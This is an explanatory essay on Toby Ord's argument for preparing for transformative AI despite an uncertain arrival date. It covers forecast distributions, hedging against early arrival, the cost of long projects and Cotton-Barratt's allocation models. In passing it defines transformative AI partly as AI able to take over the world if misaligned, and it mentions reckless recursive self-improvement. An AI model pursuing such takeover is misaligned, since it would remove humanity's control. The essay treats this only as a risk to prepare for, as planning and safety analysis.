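# Toby Ord's case for preparing for early transformative AI when its arrival date is uncertain

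## What is being forecast, and what a wide forecast means

AI timelines are estimates of how long artificial intelligence will take to reach a stated level of ability or effect on the world. Forecasters disagree about them by decades, which matters to anyone who has to plan. A government that expected AI to transform the world in three years would want emergency plans and people it could put to work this month. If it expected fifty years, it could found research institutes, train a generation of specialists and negotiate treaties at the usual pace. Nobody can tell the government which case it faces, but it still has to decide what to do in the meantime, as does any foundation or university with money to spend on the problem.

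In *Broad Timelines*, dated 19 March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people should spread their probability for the arrival of transformative AI over a wide range of dates, favouring neither early nor late arrival, and plan for the whole range. He gave a version of the argument as a talk that February at *EA Global* in San Francisco, a conference run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. He defended and extended it in *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on their careers. The interview was recorded on 2 July and posted on 6 August. Ord is a senior researcher at Oxford University, where he previously worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and wrote *The Precipice*, a book on the risks to humanity's long-term future. According to the profile *Toby Ord* published by Forethought, a research organisation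 to which he is affiliated, he has spent close to two decades considering the effects of AI and has advised Google DeepMind and the United Nations.

### Choosing what to forecast

Much of the disagreement about dates arises because people use terms differently. Some people forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the range of intellectual work a person can. Others forecast human-level AI, and others superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond any human. People also define each of these terms in different ways. Even one person's preferred definition is usually so loose that, looking back, they would struggle to name the year in which AI met it.

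Ord thinks the terms are still useful despite this, and he explains why with an analogy. Hikers in a valley see a mountain rising through cloud. They can talk sensibly about being in the cloud and being above it, and they can plan for both. As they climb, a faint haze gradually thickens and then thins. At no step can they agree that they have just entered the cloud, although an hour or two later they all agree that they are above it. The cloud stands for AGI, and the clear air above it stands for superintelligence. Both terms are useful while AGI is still some way off, but much less useful once the transition is under way.

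By early 2026, Ord thought it was becoming unclear whether AGI had already arrived. An article in *Nature* that February argued that the best existing models should count as AGI. Ord sets the bar higher, but he granted that the point was debatable and told Wiblin he could not prove that someone who disagreed with him was obviously wrong. People had expected the abilities that make up AGI to arrive together. They assumed, for example, that a machine able to prove new mathematical results at expert level would also be able to run a café at a profit, which in Ord's view AI still could not do in July 2026, even though it could do the mathematics.

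Ord therefore forecasts a later point, when AI changes civilisation, which he calls transformative AI. His examples are that AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chose this point because most plans for making the arrival of AI go well have to produce results before then. The assumptions behind a plan that takes longer will probably no longer hold. In the interview he called this point "the deadline for alignment", where alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

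When Ord forecasts the date of transformative AI, he uses a slightly stricter definition than that list of examples. The AI must be capable of seizing control of the world if its goals were wrong, *and* it must already be making science and technology advance twice as fast as before. Because the definition uses "and" instead of "or", the date he is forecasting is when the later of the two conditions is met. Ord told 80,000 Hours that he wanted to exclude a period in which AI systems beat humans at many things but the world has too little computing power to run many copies of them. Many people would call those systems AGI, but they would not yet meet his definition.

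Readers objected to the vagueness when Ord posted the essay on a discussion forum. One pointed out that the milestones differ a good deal from one another and that each is hard to define. People could argue for years over whether AI "could take over", just as they have argued over whether AGI is already here, and nobody has explained how to tell a permanently unemployable person from an unemployed one. On this view, Ord has replaced one vague idea with another, and his milestones will become less useful as they approach.

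Elsewhere, a reader argued that the milestones could come years apart, and found it plausible that AI would gain the ability to take over well after reaching the other two. Someone replied that if half of people were unemployable and progress had doubled, there would also be a huge fleet of AIs doing AI research. If those AIs did the conceptual work a hundred times faster than people, they would produce ten years' worth of human ideas in about five weeks. The person replying thought that this, plus a month of retraining, would be enough to reach wildly superhuman AI. The two ended up disagreeing about whether AI could do most paid work while staying well below human level at some kinds of thinking, and whether that situation could last.

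Ord accepted that his milestones are vague and could be reached at different times, but he knew of no precise definition that would serve the same purpose. Forecasters often use the year in which AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Anyone who has that date still needs a second forecast, of how it relates to the date by which alignment has to work. The precise threshold also distorts the question, because it makes the answer depend on the last 1% of jobs. Some of those may stay with humans because of legal responsibility or personal relationships, which have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

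A threshold of "could take over if it were misaligned" seems right for planning, but it is open to much the same complaint that Ord made about other forecasts in the interview. He objected to people predicting when AI of a given level *could* exist if nothing got in the way, because no event can ever show them wrong.

Ord forecasts when transformative AI *will* exist. If governments agreed on a moratorium and it held until 2045, the right answer would be 2045 or later, even if laboratories could have built the system in 2032. Wiblin was more interested in when it could first be built, because people must decide by then whether to go ahead. Ord answered that which date matters more depends on who is asking. A researcher choosing between adjusting today's alignment methods and looking for fundamentally different ones can use every year that a moratorium provides. (A diplomat trying to bring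 the moratorium about can hardly count on those extra years, so Wiblin's date looks like the better one for her.) Because Ord forecasts when the system will exist, his later dates include futures in which people could have built it sooner but decided not to.

### Reading Ord's distribution

A forecast of this kind is a probability distribution over the possible arrival dates. The median is the date by which arrival is 50% likely, and the mode is the most likely date. The 80% interval leaves a 10% chance that arrival comes before it and a 10% chance that arrival comes after it, so the forecaster thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that the date falls outside the interval. Scientists more often quote a 95% interval, which leaves out less, but Ord prefers 80% because he thinks it fairly expresses which dates a person finds credible.

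Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038. His 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100 years, and he puts the chance of arrival within five years at about 1 in 5. Counting from March 2026, those few numbers are enough to sketch the curve:

| Period | Chance of arrival in it | Average chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 years, to 2029 | 10% | 3.3% |
| Next 2 years, to 2031 | 10% | 5% |
| Next 7 years, to 2038 | 30% | 4.3% |
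| Next 88 years, to 2126 | 40% | 0.5% |
| After 2126, if ever | 10% | |

The forecast is right-skewed, meaning that its curve rises quickly, peaks early and then declines over a very long time. The early end of the interval is 9 years before the median, and the late end is 88 years after it. The most likely single year for arrival is almost certainly before 2038, although arrival by that most likely year is improbable. Ord thinks everyone's distribution should have roughly this shape, and he uses "broad timelines" to mean holding a distribution this wide.

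If the milestones fall two or three years apart, the vagueness of the threshold hardly matters over an interval 97 years wide, but it matters a lot over the next few years. Ord gives a 20% chance of arrival within five years and 10% within three, so a definition that AI would meet two years later than his would roughly halve the chance of arrival by 2031. Two people who agree on how AI will develop could still give a minister quite different odds of arrival during her term if they define the threshold differently.

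If the minister asks for one number and her adviser correctly gives the median, 2038, she will almost certainly misunderstand it. Ord's own example is a median four years away, which nearly everyone would hear as "between 3 and 5 years". In the same way, she will hear something like 2036 to 2040. But Ord's figures give that window a chance of about 1 in 5 at most, since the yearly probability is probably already falling by then. She will also miss the 1 in 5 chance of arrival by 2031, which is a reason to have an emergency plan now, and conclude that the matter can be left to later ministers. And she will not see that the 50% chance of arrival after 2038, some of it long after, is a reason to start institutions that take decades to mature.

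A single-number forecast also goes out of date. Suppose transformative AI has not arrived by 2031. Ord had placed 20% of his probability on the years up to then, so the remaining 80% has to be scaled up to 100%. The new median is where the old curve had reached 60% (the 20% that has passed plus half of the remaining 80%), which is some way past 2038. The median has moved later although nobody made a mistake and the only new information is that transformative AI has not arrived yet. To a minister, it will look as if the experts were wrong again. Ord worries about this loss of credibility. He writes that most people treat a named year as the moment when they may start complaining that the event has not happened. He expects some of that in 2027, because so many news outlets reported the scenario *AI 2027* as a precise prediction when it was meant as an illustration.

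In the interview, Ord's preferred summary was "We don't know", which he admits in the essay understates how much information the curve contains. When a reader asked how to explain the forecast to friends who struggle with statistics, he suggested saying that leading forecasters cannot rule out transformative AI arriving before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. This version conveys the risk of early arrival but omits the long tail of later dates, and by Ord's own numbers the chance of arrival before 2040 is only slightly above 50%.

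### Likely dates and dates that matter

People who agree on the probability distribution may still talk about different parts of it, and Ord thinks this causes a substantial share of the disagreement over timelines. Those who fear AI and those who sell it focus on the next few years, because a transformation that soon would be enormous and has a decent chance of happening. More conservative commentators reply that it is more likely to come in 10 to 20 years than in two or three, and under Ord's distribution both groups are correct.

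To decide where to direct effort, a planner has to multiply the probability that AI arrives at a given time by the leverage of work aimed at that time. Leverage is how much good a unit of effort does if AI arrives then, regardless of how likely that is. An hour's work on safety may do more good in a world that has three years left and few people working on the problem than in a world with thirty years left and a large profession. An unlikely date with high leverage can therefore deserve more attention than its probability alone would justify, and so can a distant date if somebody has a project that would grow for decades.

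Ord's advice to governments also rests on a distinction between hedging against early arrival and betting on it. Hedging means giving early arrival somewhat more effort than its probability alone would warrant while still preparing for later dates, whereas betting means acting as if early arrival were certain and neglecting later dates. Suppose a funder accepts Ord's 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years. If she spends a third of her budget on work that would help in that case, and the rest on work that takes longer to produce results, she is hedging. She is betting if she spends the whole budget on the first kind of work and rejects every project that needs six years, even though her own estimate implies a 4 in 5 chance that transformative AI will not arrive within five years.

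## Ord's argument: hedge against early arrival, but do not bet on it

Ord does not number the steps of his argument for hedging. Written out in order, they come to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody knows, even roughly, when transformative AI will arrive.
2. It could credibly arrive within the next few years.
3. The sooner it arrives, the less prepared the world will be.
4. The uncertainty will probably last until transformative AI is almost here, and by then it will be too late for most kinds of preparation.

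*Conclusion:* people should start now and give early arrival more effort than its probability alone would warrant, while still preparing for later dates.

Ord needs premise 1 to stop a planner from settling on a single date. He defends it by noting that experts have disagreed for years and that they know different things. An economist who has studied earlier waves of automation knows things about machines replacing workers that an AI researcher may not, and vice versa. When two well-informed people disagree, each has the clearer view about half the time, so anyone with a narrow range of dates has to believe that many of her peers are wrong. Even the forecasters best known for early dates have wide ranges. In July, Ord reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave a 10% chance of arrival within nine months and a 10% chance of arrival after 2040.

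Ord needs premise 2 because uncertainty alone would not call for emergency plans. If the credible dates ran from 2060 to 2160, governments could wait a while, however unsure they were. He supports the premise with his estimate of a 1 in 5 chance of arrival within five years, which he gave in March and repeated in July. In November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on how much AI is speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic, and several forecasters moved their dates earlier. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Ord's colleague Tom Davidson (2026) shifted strongly towards earlier dates in *Updates from METR report*. The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) was unpersuaded. He argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI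 are Wrong* that AI systems at OpenAI and Google handle much shorter tasks in real work than the fast forecasts imply. Early arrival therefore looks more credible than it did when Ord wrote, though informed people still disagree about it.

Premise 3 matters most because it is Ord's only reason for giving early arrival a larger share of effort than its probability. A planner who accepted only the other three premises could give early arrival a fifth of her effort, in line with Ord's odds. She should give it more only if work aimed at early arrival has more leverage.

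Ord spends little time defending this premise. In the essay he says that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, so an extra person makes more difference now. He also bets that if transformative AI arrived within two years, it would be because a laboratory had recklessly started recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI. In the interview with 80,000 Hours he says this would leave people less prepared, because he expects it to speed up AI's capabilities more than safety research or governance. Society would also miss the weaker versions of the technology that it usually learns from. For example, people had a few slow cars for years before they had to cope with many fast ones.

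However, if only two years are left, the world might be so unprepared that extra effort would make little difference. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) sees a substantial chance, though below 50%, of superintelligence in 2027. He has not seen any plan that would make it likely to go well if it came then, and he concludes that the world needs more time. If he is right, hedging against the very earliest dates mostly means trying to delay superintelligence. Ord's argument therefore depends on a further, unstated assumption that people can still do something useful about early arrival.

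Ord uses premise 4 to answer someone who accepts the argument so far but would still like to wait for better information. His advice to keep preparing for later dates rests on premise 1, since the credible dates run far beyond the next few years. He recommends putting "somewhat more" effort into preparing for early arrival than the raw probabilities would warrant, but gives no figure.

### Two mistakes a minister could make

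Ord worries that when an expert explains all this to a minister, she may hear "we do not know" as permission to believe what suits her. If the experts cannot rule out 2045, and 2045 would be convenient, she assumes 2045. Ord compares this to someone who keeps eating a food they like after learning that experts disagree about whether it is safe. The experts cannot rule out the inconvenient dates either, so the minister has no good grounds for dismissing them.

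Ord illustrates the mistake with a volcano. In the essay, a mayor learns that there is a 20% chance of an eruption next year but carries on as if there won't be one, because the experts find that credible too. The longer version, from the interview that 80,000 Hours posted in August, is more useful. In it, some experts say the volcano could erupt within a year, and others say ten years or more. A year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the mayor needs an evacuation plan that the town can use if it sees signs of an eruption. He also needs to start on the earthworks, because the volcano may stay quiet for a decade and the town would otherwise waste years it could have spent building them.

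The mayor would also go wrong by averaging the experts' answers. Suppose he gets about five years, an estimate neither group gave, and orders earthworks on a five-year schedule with no evacuation plan. If the volcano erupts in the first year, the town will have half-dug trenches and no way to get people out. Ord thinks the mayor cannot plan well around any single year.

Governments can prepare for AI with both quick and slow measures. RAND, an American policy research organisation, has proposed a "Freedom of Action" strategy, under which the United States would spend money now to keep its options open. Jack Clark's summary in *Import AI 473* (2026) includes emergency plans for responding to crises, an overhaul of the country's security institutions, and teaching the public about AI. A government could write the emergency plans fairly quickly, but the other two measures would take years. Ord's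 example of slow work is an international treaty against superintelligence. He does not expect it to achieve anything in its first year, because people would first have to become aware of the threat, but he thinks it could be among the best things anyone can do.

The comparison with a volcano is imperfect because governments have some influence over when transformative AI arrives, whereas the mayor cannot affect when the volcano erupts. A minister for AI could therefore work on postponing transformative AI. Governments could agree on a moratorium, for example, and Ord's own forecast allows for that.

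The other mistake is to wait until the uncertainty clears. Waiting is sensible when the answer will arrive in time to use it, but Ord thinks that in this case it will not. He expects that by the time everyone can see what is happening, governments will have only knee-jerk responses left. In his view, a minister who puts off the decision to keep her options open has in effect chosen one of the bluntest and least effective responses available. In the volcano example, signs of an eruption might give the town enough time to carry out an evacuation plan that was already written, but certainly not enough to build earthworks.

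Scientists can add to the delay because, as Ord noted in a forum reply to a reader, they usually stay silent until the evidence for a claim is strong, for example until it passes a standard statistical test. He thinks this is the wrong norm for AI timelines because the stakes are very high and policymakers need whatever partial evidence there is. Whether governments could safely wait for particular warning signs is a separate empirical question, and in the essay Ord asserts premise 4 more than he argues for it.

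In the interview, Wiblin raised a failure that seemed even stranger to him. Some governments, or people in them, already accept that transformative AI could come soon, but this has almost no effect on what they do. Wiblin's explanation was that institutions are hard to move and react strongly against the idea that the future could be radically different. He saw some reason for that, since people do not want their governments to change direction overnight. Ord responded by warning ministers not to treat uncertainty as permission to believe what suits them. But correcting that error of reasoning would not help with officials who reason well and still do nothing.

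### A sprint or a marathon

Ord says that people preparing for transformative AI are in a race, but do not know whether it is a sprint or a marathon. They have to finish preparing before AI arrives, and nobody can tell them when that will be.

In a sprint, a planner has to work with what exists today, including the current government and the people who already know the subject. She drops anything that won't be ready in time, and she can ask her staff to work at a pace nobody could keep up for ten years. If the race turns out to be a marathon, these choices leave her with an exhausted staff, an empty budget and nobody trained to take over. A marathon calls for steadier spending and work that grows over time. One of Ord's examples is a European alternative to American AI, which would be pointless to start if transformative AI is two years away but could be the most important thing to work on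 if it is ten years away.

Ord insists that nobody can slack off whether the race is a sprint or a marathon, since a marathon runner also has to keep moving. But he does not accept that everybody should sprint just because the race could be a sprint. A single runner has to choose a pace before she knows the distance, but a society has many runners, so some can sprint while others keep a pace they can hold for a decade.

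Ord's race is to prepare for transformative AI before it arrives, which is different from the races between AI companies and between the United States and China. A company that speeds up gains on its rivals, but it also brings transformative AI closer and leaves everyone else less time to prepare.

One reader of Ord's essay thought the AI companies were already exploiting this confusion. By this reader's account, Anthropic and others reason that powerful AI could come soon, so they should get to the forefront and do their best to make it safe, and then they push the forefront forward. Someone replied that advice about timelines was not meant for the companies' employees, since the companies exist to create AGI and their structures do not let them choose to go slower. The first reader answered that the worry also covers people who fund or support those companies in the hope of reducing the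 risk. That seems right, because a funder who believes AI may come soon has a reason to pay for preparation but needs a further argument to pay for faster AI.

Ord argues directly against a race between countries. He asked Wiblin to consider how China would respond if the United States came close to building a superintelligence that could disarm China. China's nuclear arsenal would lose all its value once that system was switched on, so China would have a strong incentive to threaten nuclear retaliation beforehand. Ord compares this to Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield, which looked defensive but gave the Soviet Union a reason to strike first because it would have made Soviet missiles worthless. He would prefer the two countries to agree not to build superintelligence, and he thinks both would see this as in their interest once the danger was clear. RAND's strategy, as Clark describes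 it, aims both to secure American geopolitical advantage and to ensure that humanity survives with its agency intact. A planner could accept Ord's whole case for hedging and still reject the aim of American advantage.

### How much a long project loses

Ord told 80,000 Hours that he was frustrated by people who go much further than hedging and declare that everybody should work only on things that will make a demonstrable difference within about a year. Someone moving into AI policy from another profession might need that whole year to learn the subject, so following that rule would mean not trying. Wiblin had not heard anyone go quite that far, but he suspected that people who say such things are exasperated by how little urgency they see elsewhere. Ord agreed that this was probably the reason.

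Ord uses the example of writing a book to show how much value a long project loses to the risk of early AI arrival. He thinks a book takes about five years to have its effect. The author has to plan it, find a publisher and write it. Publication takes about another year, and the book then needs a year or more to influence readers. Ord estimates a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives first. If the book would be worthless in that case, the risk reduces its expected value by 20%, which he calls the haircut.

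A quicker project beats the book only if it is worth more than 80% as much. (The quicker project could also come too late. If it takes a year, Ord's figures give that a chance of about 3%, which raises the bar from 80% to about 83%.) The same sum works for other lengths of project, using the distribution Ord gave in March 2026:

| Time until the project pays off | Chance that AI arrives first | Share of value that remains | How many times better it must be than a project that pays off at once |
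|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 10% | 90% | 1.1 |
| 5 years | 20% | 80% | 1.25 |
| 10 years | about 40% | about 60% | about 1.7 |
| 12 years | 50% | 50% | 2 |

These numbers are small compared with the differences in impact between projects. Ord thinks it is not that uncommon for a person's best long project to have ten times the impact of her best short one. After a 20% discount, the long project would still have eight times the expected impact. The chance of being too late would have to reach 90% before the two had equal expected impact, so someone who expects transformative AI much sooner than Ord does could still rationally choose the long project. Wiblin made the same point about a 50% discount.

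Ord takes his evidence for such large multiples partly from his own life. In 2009 he and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members give part of their income to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have joined, and he reckons that together they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. He also nearly didn't write *The Precipice* because he thought AGI might be too close, and he now considers the book one of the best things he has done. These examples show that long projects can have an enormous impact, but not how often they do. Most new organisations never reach 10,000 members, and anyone choosing a project has to include the failures when estimating its average result. Whether writing the book was a good bet also depended on the odds when he decided to write it, not on whether AI happened to arrive before publication.

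The haircut also leaves out Ord's support for premise 3, which is that fewer people work on AI safety and governance now than probably will later. This makes direct work in those fields worth more now, and Ord accepts that the added value sometimes matters more than the chance of being too late. Taking both into account, he guesses that a person's best option would still be her best about half the time if it took 5 to 10 years to produce results.

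Ord's guess that only half of long plans survive is more cautious than the table suggests. If the haircut were the only consideration, a plan that takes 5 to 10 years would only have to be about 1.25 to 1.7 times as good as the best quick one. Most long plans would meet that threshold, since Ord says that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. He must therefore be giving considerable weight to the other advantages of quick work. If neglect doubles the value of work done now, for instance, the long plan has to be about 2.5 to 3.3 times as good. But Ord has no data on how people's options compare, and the fraction that survive could easily be a third or two thirds.

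Ord thinks people reject long projects partly because they imagine how they would feel if the gamble failed. An author three and a half years into a book, with the publisher about to typeset it, would be furious with herself if transformative AI arrived that week, and Ord admits he would be too. But she would feel that way in only one case out of five, so by his figures the book was the right choice unless she could have done something else worth more than 80% as much.

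### Who should do what

Ord gives different advice to different people because he thinks they are making opposite mistakes. He urges governments, civil society and academics to do more about early arrival, which most of them barely consider. He thinks the professionals who already work on making AI go well are hedging strongly against it, and that some may have started to bet on it. He told Wiblin that he often criticizes friends and colleagues for being overconfident about early dates, but that governments are making the bigger mistake.

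He is unsure about the specialists, because nobody has a full picture of what they are all working on. He has noticed many more public pleas for work aimed at early dates than at late ones. A reader of Ord's essay looked at the work itself and came to a different conclusion. By this reader's account, people are doing too little to delay transformative AI compared with how much they do on alignment, and alignment looks less promising the less time there is. Many others study problems besides alignment on the assumption that there will be plenty of time. The reader had seen almost no reports in that area that ask how anyone would solve the problem if AI came soon. Both observations could be accurate, since people can talk constantly about early arrival while doing work that needs ten years. Neither Ord nor the reader offered a count of projects or spending, so it remains unclear whether specialists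 as a group are betting. (Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, objected that most people should focus on early arrival anyway.)

A government has to prepare for every date that experts find credible. It is responsible for its citizens whenever transformative AI arrives, and if it ignores the next three years, no other body has the authority to take emergency measures in its place. Mowshowitz expects AI much sooner than Ord does but holds plans to the same standard. He thinks a plan is bad if it would not be ready in time for crucial events in 2027, or if it depends on those events happening in 2027 and has no fallback if they come later.

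Individuals can specialise, because other people can cover the dates they neglect. Ord thinks Greenblatt is right to keep doing work that is useful soon. He also thinks it would be a mistake to tell Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, to drop his search for fundamentally safer kinds of AI for something quicker. Countries would find it easier to agree to delay superintelligence if somebody could show them another way to get the benefits. Ord would also support a person who has a 50% chance of reaching a senior government post on AI by 2035, particularly if she has already spent a year working towards it. One young reader of Ord's essay found this heartening. A student who believes that only the next two years count can offer little beyond some desperate gesture, but she has time to prepare to be useful in ten years.

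This works only if someone considers the whole portfolio, a job Ord gives to funders, career advisers and people who build movements. He also suggested that someone start a list of the things people would wish they had begun now if transformative AI turned out to be 10 or 15 years away. Wiblin proposed adding an organisation to work out what governments should do when there is no work left for people. He knew of none with that mission and thought building one would take about three years. Each potential founder may have a good reason to choose faster work, but if they all choose it, the organisation won't exist by the time governments need it.

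## Why an uncertain date raises the value of early preparation: the arithmetic

Ord gives no figure for how much extra effort early arrival deserves. The arithmetic for working that out is over ten years old. It grew out of *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, an essay of July 2014 in which Ord advised people to leave most of the direct research until later. (An existential risk is one that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.)

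### When an hour of work is worth most

In 2014, Ord asked how much the value of an hour's work depends on when somebody does it. He described five effects, and only nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing in advance what work will be needed, favours waiting. A researcher who spends ten years trying to make AI safe may discover that she chose the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved it anyway. Ord found it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

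The other four effects favour starting early. Course setting means noticing that a movement is heading the wrong way and redirecting it. A movement training specialists for a risk that turns out to be minor wastes less effort the sooner somebody notices. Self-improvement means gaining lasting abilities that need little upkeep, for example by earning a degree, which is worth more at the start of a career than near the end. Growth is work that produces more work later. Ord thought an early hour spent building a movement could well yield a hundred hours of other people's labour, but he warned that a movement may lose its values or collapse if it grows too fast.

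The last effect, serial depth, applies when one stage has to finish before the next can begin, as when building a skyscraper floor by floor. Extra workers can't speed up such a project much, so work has to start early. Ord was least sure about this effect, because the business examples he knew suggested a head start of only a couple of years.

Ord concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and then turn to direct research. He allowed for some early research, such as work to find out whether a risk was credible or to get the attention of academics who would later do much more of it.

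That advice depended on the date. In 2014, Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate for roughly human-level AI was 2040, and he thought most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. His 2026 median for transformative AI is 2038, which is almost the same calendar year but only 12 years away. The decade he set aside for growth is also over. Ord's list of effects still looks right, but people now have much less reason to postpone direct research than they did in 2014.

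### Cotton-Barratt's argument

The 2014 essay mostly treats the date as known. A reader commenting on a forum copy, cross-posted from the Global Priorities Project, considered an uncertain date. Suppose AI might arrive in 10 years or in 50, and most safety research will happen after year 20. Someone working today then supplies a much larger fraction of all the research if AI arrives in 10 years than if it arrives in 50. Another reader objected that the advantage cancels out, because whoever starts first takes the easy problems and leaves harder ones to her successors. That is a fair point about the order in which people work on a single problem, but it doesn't affect the comparison between arrival dates. If AI arrives in 10 years, most of the successors never get to do any work.

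Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute, turned this thought into explicit models. Ord commented on the drafts. The argument rests on three assumptions:

1. People do not know when they will have to face a given risk.
2. Extra work on a problem has diminishing returns.
3. More people will work on the problem in the future.

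If AI comes early, people will have had less time to work on safety, and perhaps less interest in it, so the total work done will be small. Because returns diminish, an extra unit of work does more good when little has been done. People alive today are also the only ones who can help if AI comes early, while many others will be able to help if it comes late. The argument needs all three assumptions. With constant returns, for example, an extra unit of work would do the same good however much work other people did.

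In Cotton-Barratt's model of diminishing returns, the chance of solving a problem rises with the logarithm of total effort, so the value of one extra unit of effort is proportional to 1 divided by the total. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, it might take ten researcher-years or ten thousand, and it makes sense to spread probability roughly evenly over those orders of magnitude. Each doubling of effort then has about the same chance of solving the problem, so going from 10 researchers to 20 helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

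He defined "soon" as within 20 years of 2015 and "later" as the 50 years after that, and collected estimates from colleagues at the institute:

| Factor | Range of estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of AI soon, divided by probability of AI later | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work to AI soon, divided by its relevance to AI later | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| Total resources the later problem will receive, divided by the total for the soon problem | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
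| Work already done on the later problem, divided by work already done on the soon problem | 1 to 10 | 3 |

People can see more clearly what would help with AI that arrives soon, and this nearsightedness is a reason to prepare for early arrival. In 2014, Ord used the same effect as a reason to delay research.

The first model assumes that work done today doesn't affect how much work others do later. By these estimates, an extra unit of work on early AI is worth about 3.3 times as much as one on later AI (0.22 × 1.5 × 10, the product of the first three medians), even though early AI is less than a quarter as likely.

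The second model is based on the opposite assumption, that all work attracts more work. If somebody increases the total work ever done on a problem by 1%, the total stays 1% higher from then on. With logarithmic returns, that 1% is worth the same whenever the deadline comes, so having less time no longer raises the value of early work. The comparison then depends only on the probability of each case and how much work a 1% increase takes, which is less where people have done less so far. The result is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work on later AI is about one and a half times as valuable as work on early AI.

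Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models, which he had built to err in opposite directions. He took them as weak evidence for more work on early AI, and as better evidence that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other. An unusually good opportunity in one will therefore often be better than a typical opportunity in the other. The inputs are too uncertain to support much more than that, since multiplying the lowest estimates for the first model gives about 0.12 and multiplying the highest gives about 150. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that switching from one colleague's numbers to another's could reverse the answer.

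Ord also asked whether people would neglect early AI if nobody corrected them. People like close, concrete problems, which might draw them towards it, but they hate to look silly. If someone spends twenty years preparing for an event with a 1% chance, then in most of the other 99% of cases it will seem afterwards that the event was never going to happen. He thought the fear of looking silly was probably stronger. This also made him worry about his own advice, because a large and confident effort aimed at early AI could discredit the whole subject if AI took longer.

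Ord's boundary between soon and later is 2035. On his 2026 figures, transformative AI has a little under a 40% chance of arriving before then and about the same chance of arriving in the following 50 years, so the first factor in the table would now be close to 1 instead of 0.22. If the other factors had stayed the same, preparing for early AI would look several times more valuable than it did in 2015. Those factors have probably changed, though. AI safety has grown a great deal since then, so the early case may no longer be so short of workers compared with the later one.

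### A worked example

A small calculation, with numbers chosen purely for illustration, shows how far effort and probability can come apart. A planner has 100 units of effort to divide between early and late arrival, and thinks early arrival has a 20% chance. If AI comes early, other people will have supplied 20 units of useful work. If it comes late, they will have supplied 300, because the field will have had time to grow. With logarithmic returns, she should choose the amount *x* for early arrival that maximises

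*p* · ln(*E* + *x*) + (1 − *p*) · ln(*L* + *B* − *x*)

Here *p* is the probability of early arrival, *B* is her budget, and *E* and *L* are the amounts that others supply in the early and late cases. At the best split, her last unit is worth the same in either place, so *p*/(*E* + *x*) equals (1 − *p*)/(*L* + *B* − *x*). Rearranging gives

*x* = *p*(*L* + *B*) − (1 − *p*)*E* = 0.2 × 400 − 0.8 × 20 = 64

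She should give 64% of her effort to the early case, even though it has only a 20% chance of happening. With logarithmic returns, the best division of everyone's combined effort matches the probabilities, so the early case should get 20% of the total. Others have given it far less than that, and she spends most of her budget making up the difference. Her work and everybody else's come to 420 units, and her choice brings the early case to 84 of them, which is exactly 20%.

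The formula can also give early arrival a smaller share than its probability. If others will supply only 20 units in the late case as well, *x* falls to 8, which is less than the 20 she would give by simply following the probability. In general, early arrival deserves more than its probability only if the ratio of *L* to *E* is greater than the odds against early arrival, which are 4 to 1 at a 20% chance. Ord's case therefore needs more than a world that is less prepared if AI comes early. People working later have to outnumber those working now by a wide enough margin, and the required margin grows as early arrival becomes less likely. With *L* at 300, the planner should give early arrival nothing once its probability drops below about 4.8%.

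The answer of 64 also depends on things the example leaves out or takes for granted. Changing them one at a time gives very different allocations:

| Change to the example | Units for early arrival, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 64 |
| Effort saved for the late case triples before anyone uses it | 24 |
| Success is worth half as much if AI comes early | 27 |
| Success is worth twice as much if AI comes early | 100 |
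| Returns follow a square root instead of a logarithm | 5 |

The second row shows the effect of growth. Recruiting or investing can turn one unit today into several later, which was Ord's main reason in 2014 for postponing direct work. Growth also casts doubt on treating *L* as fixed, because the 300 units will be available only if somebody recruits the people who supply them.

The next two rows concern the stakes, which the example treats as equal. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* gives one reason they may differ. The years before superintelligence could carry an unusually high annual risk of catastrophe, for example from engineered pandemics or great-power war. If so, a civilisation that reaches superintelligence sooner spends less time exposed to those dangers, which makes solving the early case worth more.

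The last row makes it hardest to settle on a firm number. It uses a square root, which also describes diminishing returns, though milder ones, and the hedge almost disappears. Cotton-Barratt warned that his models' results depended heavily on the logarithm. His reason for using a logarithm is good when nobody knows how hard the problem is, as with alignment, but weaker for something like an evacuation plan, where officials have a fair idea of what the job involves.

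The example also assumes that each unit of work helps in only one case, but many real projects help in both. At the best split, a unit that helped fully in both cases would be worth two specialised units, so a project 60% as useful as specialised work in each case would still be the better choice. Training officials who understand AI could be such a project, if the training is quick enough to matter when AI comes early.

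### How fast to spend money

A funder can invest money and spend it later, but effort that nobody uses this year is lost. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer modeled the choice between spending money now and saving it. They imagined a single funder controlling all the money that the effective altruism community had set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder can spend on research or on influence over AI developers, or leave the money to grow.

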